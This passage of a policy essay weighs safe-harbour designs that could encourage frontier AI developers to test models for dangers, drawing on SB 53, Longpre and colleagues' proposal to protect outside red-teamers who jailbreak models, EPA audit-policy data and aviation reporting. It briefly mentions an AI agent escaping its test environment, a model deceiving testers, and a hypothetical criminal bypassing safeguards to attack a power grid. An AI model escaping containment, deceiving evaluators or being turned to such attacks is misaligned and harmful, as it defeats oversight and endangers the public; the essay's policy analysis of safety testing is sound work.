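California depends heavily on insiders to enforce SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state relies on the press, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects certain employees who report that their company has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An employee whose manager turned down a test would have trouble using either protection, because declining a test the company never promised doesn't break the law, and without the test the employee may have little evidence of a specific danger.

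## Safe harbours: the proposals and their record

SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns. Legislators could also protect companies, so that a developer has less to lose if it looks for dangers and finds one. A safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from some penalty or liability if it meets stated conditions. State AI laws already contain a small one, the exception for deception that a test was meant to elicit.

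People use the term for at least five arrangements. A developer that fears a bad result can skip the test, test shallowly, keep the result off paper or leave it out of what it publishes, and each arrangement discourages different parts of this:

| Design | What it offers | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduced penalties for self-reporting** | A smaller fine for a company that promptly reports and fixes a violation | Keeping quiet, and skipping tests if the fine was the reason for skipping them |
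| **Audit privilege** | Test records stay out of court or away from regulators | Leaving results unrecorded, and perhaps skipping tests or running shallow ones |
| **Confidential reporting** | Officials or a neutral body see the finding, but the public doesn't, or doesn't learn whose it is | Hiding findings from officials |
| **Immunity for meeting a standard** | Protection from lawsuits for a company that passes an approved test | Skipping the approved test, but not stopping there |
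| **Protection for outside researchers** | Outsiders can test a model without risking a lawsuit or their accounts | None of the four directly, though outsiders may find what the developer missed |

Audit privilege goes further than attorney-client privilege because it can cover a company's review of itself even if no lawyer took part. It also makes one of the four practices easier by giving a developer a legal reason not to publish a privileged result.

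### Proposals for AI

Before any state had a law on frontier developers, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report test results, dangerous capabilities and near misses to the government, and share some of this with one another and with independent experts. They also raised the critics' worry, as one of several obstacles, that a legal duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously.

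Under one proposal, a statute could protect companies from liability arising from their reports, as some environmental and financial rules do. Developers would give commercially sensitive details only to the government. Competitors and outside experts would receive reports that could damage a company's reputation, but with the company's name removed. Only developers that contributed reports would receive those from other companies.

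Kolt and colleagues don't settle how far the liability protection would go. It might only stop the victims of a cyberattack from using the developer's report as evidence, or it might stop them from suing over the attack at all. Anonymity wouldn't protect a developer from the agency with the power to restrict its model, because officials would know which company had sent each report. Competitors could often guess who sent a report, because there are so few frontier developers, and Kolt and colleagues accept that the tests it describes may identify the company.

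In 2025, California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, a bill to give AI developers legal immunity for meeting a standard. An early version would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

A defence like that gives a developer a strong reason to get certified but little reason to learn more afterwards. If the certifier's tests missed a danger, the developer would be better protected in court than if it had found the danger itself. Developers would also prefer lenient certifiers, a problem Anthropic calls evaluator shopping.

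By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic opposed broad protection from liability. In its plan for federal law, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" and wants developers to remain accountable for severe harms. Anthropic went further, arguing that complying with a federal AI law shouldn't give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. Under Anthropic's approach, a developer could pass every required test and still have its own results used against it in court.

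Both companies support narrower protections. OpenAI wants legal certainty for developers that share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents with one another. Anthropic would exempt incident reports from public-records laws, as existing state law does. These measures make it easier to share a finding, but they have little effect on whether a developer runs the test.

### Protecting outside researchers

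In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) sought to protect researchers outside the companies. They reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of service of popular models prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. A researcher who attacked a model to find its flaws could lose access to it or face a lawsuit. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest.

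Longpre and colleagues describe a chilling effect on what researchers study and share. Some might choose a harmless text attack over tests of disturbing images or of a model's use of tools, and others might show their results only to close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the rules deterred from doing the research at all.

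"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) asks AI companies for two promises. The first is not to sue good-faith researchers under computer-hacking and copyright law, provided they report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second is not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could vet the researchers, so that companies couldn't admit only those friendly to them. Because these promises would cover civil lawsuits but couldn't prevent a criminal prosecution, the paper also asks governments for clear rules on testing models for illegal content.

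The proposal had some effect. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some safety research after reading a draft, and Anthropic later offered rewards for universal jailbreaks. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and called for legislators to require it if companies didn't provide it voluntarily.

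This safe harbour leaves the developer's own incentives largely unchanged, because a bad internal result would be just as useful to a plaintiff as before. It does make ignorance a little less valuable to the developer, since outsiders are more likely to find the danger anyway. But Longpre and colleagues proposed it for models already on the market, which outsiders normally test with the safeguards on. If a developer skipped a pre-release biology test on the version without safeguards, outsiders would be unlikely to discover what that test would have shown.

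### The EPA's audit policy

Environmental law has a much longer record with safe harbours. Since 1995 the EPA has offered smaller fines to companies that find and report their own violations. EPA fines generally include what the agency calls a gravity component, which reflects how serious the violation was, and a second component that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law.

EPA waives the whole gravity component for a company that meets nine conditions:

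- it found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance;
- it found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required;
- it told the EPA in writing within 21 days of anyone at the site having reasonable grounds to suspect a violation;
- it came forward before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation anyway;
- it corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days;
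- it took steps to prevent another one;
- it hadn't committed a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five;
- the violation didn't cause serious harm, create an imminent danger or breach an existing order;
- it cooperated with the EPA.

A company that misses only the first condition gets a 75% reduction. The EPA can still collect what the company saved by breaking the law. It won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the relevant conditions, and it doesn't routinely ask to see audit reports.

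Copying this policy directly would do little for frontier developers. The state AI laws don't make it a violation for a model to have a dangerous capability, so there would be no fine to waive. If a law did require developers to test for the capability, a finding from the required test wouldn't count as voluntary. Fines are also capped at $1 million for a first violation, so even a full waiver would be worth less than the $2 million that the deep test costs in the earlier examples.

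### What companies disclosed

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. But that count is little help in judging whether companies revealed anything important.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies had disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA had found through its usual enforcement:

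| | Disclosed under the policy | Found through usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures to report or keep records** | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| **Other violations, including illegal emissions** | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| **Average fine per violation, before any reduction** | $5,674 | $17,800 in the agency's own proceedings, $527,236 in court |

In one large case, the telephone company GTE admitted that it hadn't told local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Such reports can matter, because firefighters need to know where the acid is. But the lower fines suggest that the disclosed violations were usually less serious.

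Pfaff and Sanchirico think the structure of the fines may explain the pattern. Let x be the share of the fine that the EPA waives, and p the chance that it would have caught the company anyway. A company that reports pays the remaining share, 1 − x, while one that keeps quiet expects to pay p. Reporting is therefore cheaper if

x > 1 − p

If the EPA had a 10% chance of catching a company, reporting a violation would save the company money only if the EPA waived more than 90% of the fine. GTE had saved $52,264 by not filing its notices, so the EPA could waive $2.38 million, or 98% of its fine. A company that had put off buying expensive pollution equipment would have saved much more, and the EPA could still recover all of those savings.

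An AI developer that launched months early without a proper safeguard would be in the same position as the company without the equipment. The more it had gained from the violation, the less incentive a reduction in the gravity component would give it to report itself.

There are other possible explanations. Missing forms may be cheaper to find than leaks. Companies may confess to small violations to distract the regulator from large ones, or may fear that admitting to illegal emissions would bring private lawsuits. Some may also find serious violations, fix them and tell nobody, a good result that would not appear in the data. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that a policy needn't require disclosure. The regulator could instead reduce the fine whenever a company's own investigation had helped to expose the violation, so that investigating didn't raise its expected fine.

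The pattern seems to have lasted. By 2018 companies were making about 545 disclosures a year through the EPA's online system, and over half involved the same emergency-planning law as most of the early paperwork cases, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018).

### Who comes forward

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), also by Short and Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation under the policy if the EPA had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled out their industry for attention. Leniency seems to have worked best on companies that expected the EPA to catch them.

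Two EPA campaigns fit that finding. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve of the companies disclosed violations.

The other campaign more closely resembles the problem of missing AI tests. Most rock-crushing operations in Missouri hadn't run legally required emissions tests. For three months, the EPA offered them a fixed penalty, much lower than usual, if they came forward and did the tests. Forty-five companies accepted, covering 70 plants. They paid about $20,000 on average, and all of them completed the tests. The EPA then took action against companies that hadn't come forward, and settled the last of those cases for about $400,000.

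So a reduced penalty can lead companies to run tests they had been avoiding. But the law already required these tests, and an official could easily check whether a plant had run them. A regulator would find it much harder to tell whether a developer's elicitation had been too weak.

Toffel and Short also examined what happened at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act after a disclosure. Regulators then inspected the facilities less, and compliance improved. Fewer inspections could have made compliance look better than it was. However, in a 2008 version of the work, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, they also found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, which is harder to attribute to lenient inspectors. They found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records and none at those with poor records. In the 2011 version, they concluded that the improvement justified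 the lighter enforcement.

These studies can't fully separate the effect of the policy from differences between the companies that use it and those that don't. A company that was already improving its environmental management would be more likely to find violations, disclose them and have fewer later. The result for companies with poor records is discouraging for AI, because a safe harbour is most useful if it changes the behaviour of developers that would otherwise avoid looking for problems in their models.

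### State audit-privilege laws

Some companies had reason to want more than lower fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe companies in the 1990s that discovered illegal emissions from practices they had thought harmless and reported the emissions to regulators. The regulators, who might never have found out otherwise, fined the companies heavily. The best-known case involved Coors in Colorado.

Oregon passed an audit-privilege law in 1993, and within a few years more than 20 states had laws offering privilege, immunity from fines or both. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, drafted one called the *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*. Its privilege doesn't cover companies that wilfully disregard environmental law or keep breaking it, and the state can ask a judge to review an audit report in private.

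The EPA opposed these laws. Its *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* warns that some of them can hinder prosecutions and keep information about environmental harm from the public.

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing facilities to find out whether the laws led companies to audit themselves more. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, give these results:

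| | Privilege and immunity law | Audit policy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facilities that audited themselves four years earlier** | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| **Facilities that audited themselves at the time of the survey** | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| **Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation they found** | 28% | 29% | 29% |

The differences in auditing between the groups of states were small enough to be due to chance. In states with an audit law, 62% of the facilities that knew about the law said it had made no difference to their audit programme. About 90% of auditing facilities said that finding and correcting violations before an inspector did was a very important reason to audit.

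Many facilities that didn't audit still worried that regulators or courts would use the results against them. In states with privilege laws, 47% of these facilities called this a very important reason for not auditing, compared with 36% in states with only a policy. The laws evidently hadn't reassured everyone, though states may have passed them because local companies were already more worried.

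Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which had opposed these laws for years. The agency paid for the survey but didn't write the questions. A larger weakness is that managers reported whether they audited but not how thoroughly, so privilege could have made the audits more thorough without changing these percentages. Only 41% of the facilities approached took part, and those with something to hide may have been less willing.

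Even so, the survey weakens the case for making audit privilege the main remedy for AI. If fear of disclosure had been the main reason companies didn't audit, there should have been more audits in the states that removed much of that fear.

### How pilots report mistakes

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to aviation. Since 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports and looks for patterns. It has received well over a million reports.

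A pilot who files a report also gets some protection from punishment. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or lack of competence, and pilots the FAA has found in violation within the past five years don't qualify.

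These limits leave serious misconduct open to punishment, and NASA's role means that a pilot doesn't have to confess to the regulator. But the size of the archive doesn't prove that the system makes flying safer. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 government review, nearly thirty years after the system began, which found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure the system's effectiveness.

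The system also depends on people who already know what happened. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude doesn't need a test to discover it. A similar system could help AI companies share near misses, such as an agent that briefly gets out of its test environment, but it would give them little reason to look for dangers that hadn't yet appeared. Removing names would also protect companies less than it protects pilots, because there are only a few large AI developers and thousands of pilots.

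### Testing in exchange for less liability

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, proposed a safe harbour for nanotechnology, aimed directly at companies that choose not to test. Nanotechnology uses engineered materials so small that they may pass through the body's protective barriers. Sunscreens and wrinkle creams already contained such materials at the time, and scientists knew little about their long-term effects.

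Suppose a new cream has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful and stays on sale for its full run, it will cause $100 million of damage. There is a 10% chance that anyone outside the company will trace that damage to the cream. The company therefore expects to pay $2 million if it never investigates.

A study would reveal any harm partway through the run, and the company would stop selling the cream after $40 million of damage, preventing another $60 million. But the study would also prove that the cream had caused the first $40 million. If the company had to pay for all of that damage, doing the study would expose it to $8 million in expected liability, plus the cost of the study. A company that cared only about its own costs wouldn't do it.

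Dana proposes that the federal government limit the liability of companies that volunteer to test. The protection would cover only claims that a company should have tested or monitored its product better, and so should have known about a danger. A company that knew about the danger and failed to act on it, or misled the public, would get no protection. Regulators would supervise the tests, and the public could see the main results.

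The protection would also depend on testing both before and after sale. Dana warns that if companies could qualify with later tests alone, some might drop the earlier ones and investigate only after customers had used the product. Similarly, if protection for AI developers depended only on a test just before release, a developer could neglect the tests that METR recommends before internal use.

Dana had earlier criticised laws that give companies immunity for violations they find in their own audits, arguing that such laws create perverse incentives. The later proposal has tighter conditions partly because of what happened with medical devices. Federal law blocks many state-law claims against makers of certain devices that the Food and Drug Administration has approved. Companies have argued, with some success, that they needn't warn of dangers they understood if the agency had approved their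 existing warning. Immunity for certified AI models could create the same problem if a developer learned of a danger after certification.

Limiting liability can also leave injured people without compensation. Dana would prefer to require every company to carry liability insurance, so that victims can still collect, and to subsidise the premiums of companies that test. But Dana acknowledges that industries have often captured government insurance programmes.

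The case for offering developers reduced liability in exchange for testing is strongest when outsiders are unlikely to trace the harm to its source. If an AI agent breaks into a company and the company can identify the agent from server records, the developer gains little by not having tested, so it has less need of that incentive.

### One finding under four rules

Suppose a developer's testers remove a model's refusals and find that it can break into the control systems of an electricity grid. The developer releases the model. A year later, a criminal gets past the model's safeguards and uses it to cut off power to a city, and several hospital patients die.

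Opponents of safe harbours would say that victims' families need the test record because it shows what the developer knew, as Ford's crash tests did in the Pinto case. If an audit privilege kept the record out of court, a developer that had read an alarming report might look no worse than one that had made an honest mistake.

A narrower rule could limit the use of test findings in court without shielding developers from lawsuits over the release. For example, it could bar the families from using the finding against a developer that had reported it promptly and added a safeguard that the regulator accepted. The families could still sue over the deaths with other evidence. If the developer had ignored the finding, they could use the finding as well.

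The earlier examples can show how the rules differ. A dangerous model that nobody fixes has an expected harm of $500 million, and a $20 million safeguard halves it. A finding doubles the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay, unless the law keeps the finding out of court. One developer expects to pay 20% without a finding and tests only if testing saves it money. Another expects to pay 5% but tests anyway, because it wants the results for its own purposes. If the model turns out to be dangerous, this is what they do and how much expected harm remains:

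| Rule | Developer that tests only to save money | Developer that tests anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **No protection** | Doesn't test ($500m) | Tests and adds the safeguard ($250m) |
| **Audit privilege** | Tests and adds the safeguard ($250m) | Tests and does nothing ($500m) |
| **Full immunity for testing** | Tests and does nothing ($500m) | Tests and does nothing ($500m) |
| **Protection only if the developer adds the safeguard** | Tests and adds the safeguard ($250m) | Tests and adds the safeguard ($250m) |

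Audit privilege helps when a developer is afraid to test its model, but it removes the pressure to act on findings from a developer that would have tested anyway. Without privilege, the developer that would have tested anyway would expect to pay $50 million if it ignored a finding and $45 million, including the safeguard, if it acted. With privilege, ignoring the finding costs it $25 million and acting costs $32.5 million. Most facilities in the environmental survey audited themselves whether or not their state had a privilege law, so this drawback could be common.

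The narrow rule works for both developers in this example, but it can reduce what victims recover. Against the developer that tests only to save money, they could expect to recover $50 million of the remaining $250 million of harm, compared with $100 million if they could use the finding. But without the protection, that developer wouldn't have run the test, so there would have been no finding to use and the expected harm would have been twice as large.

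The rule's effect also depends on which fix the regulator accepts. If the regulator insisted on the $100 million fix that removes the danger completely, the first developer would again find it cheaper not to test.

If the law required the deep test and the state enforced it, the protection would make things worse. The first developer would choose the full fix without protection, as in the earlier example, but would stop at the cheaper safeguard with it. That is a good reason to limit a safe harbour to tests that the law doesn't already require, as the EPA does.
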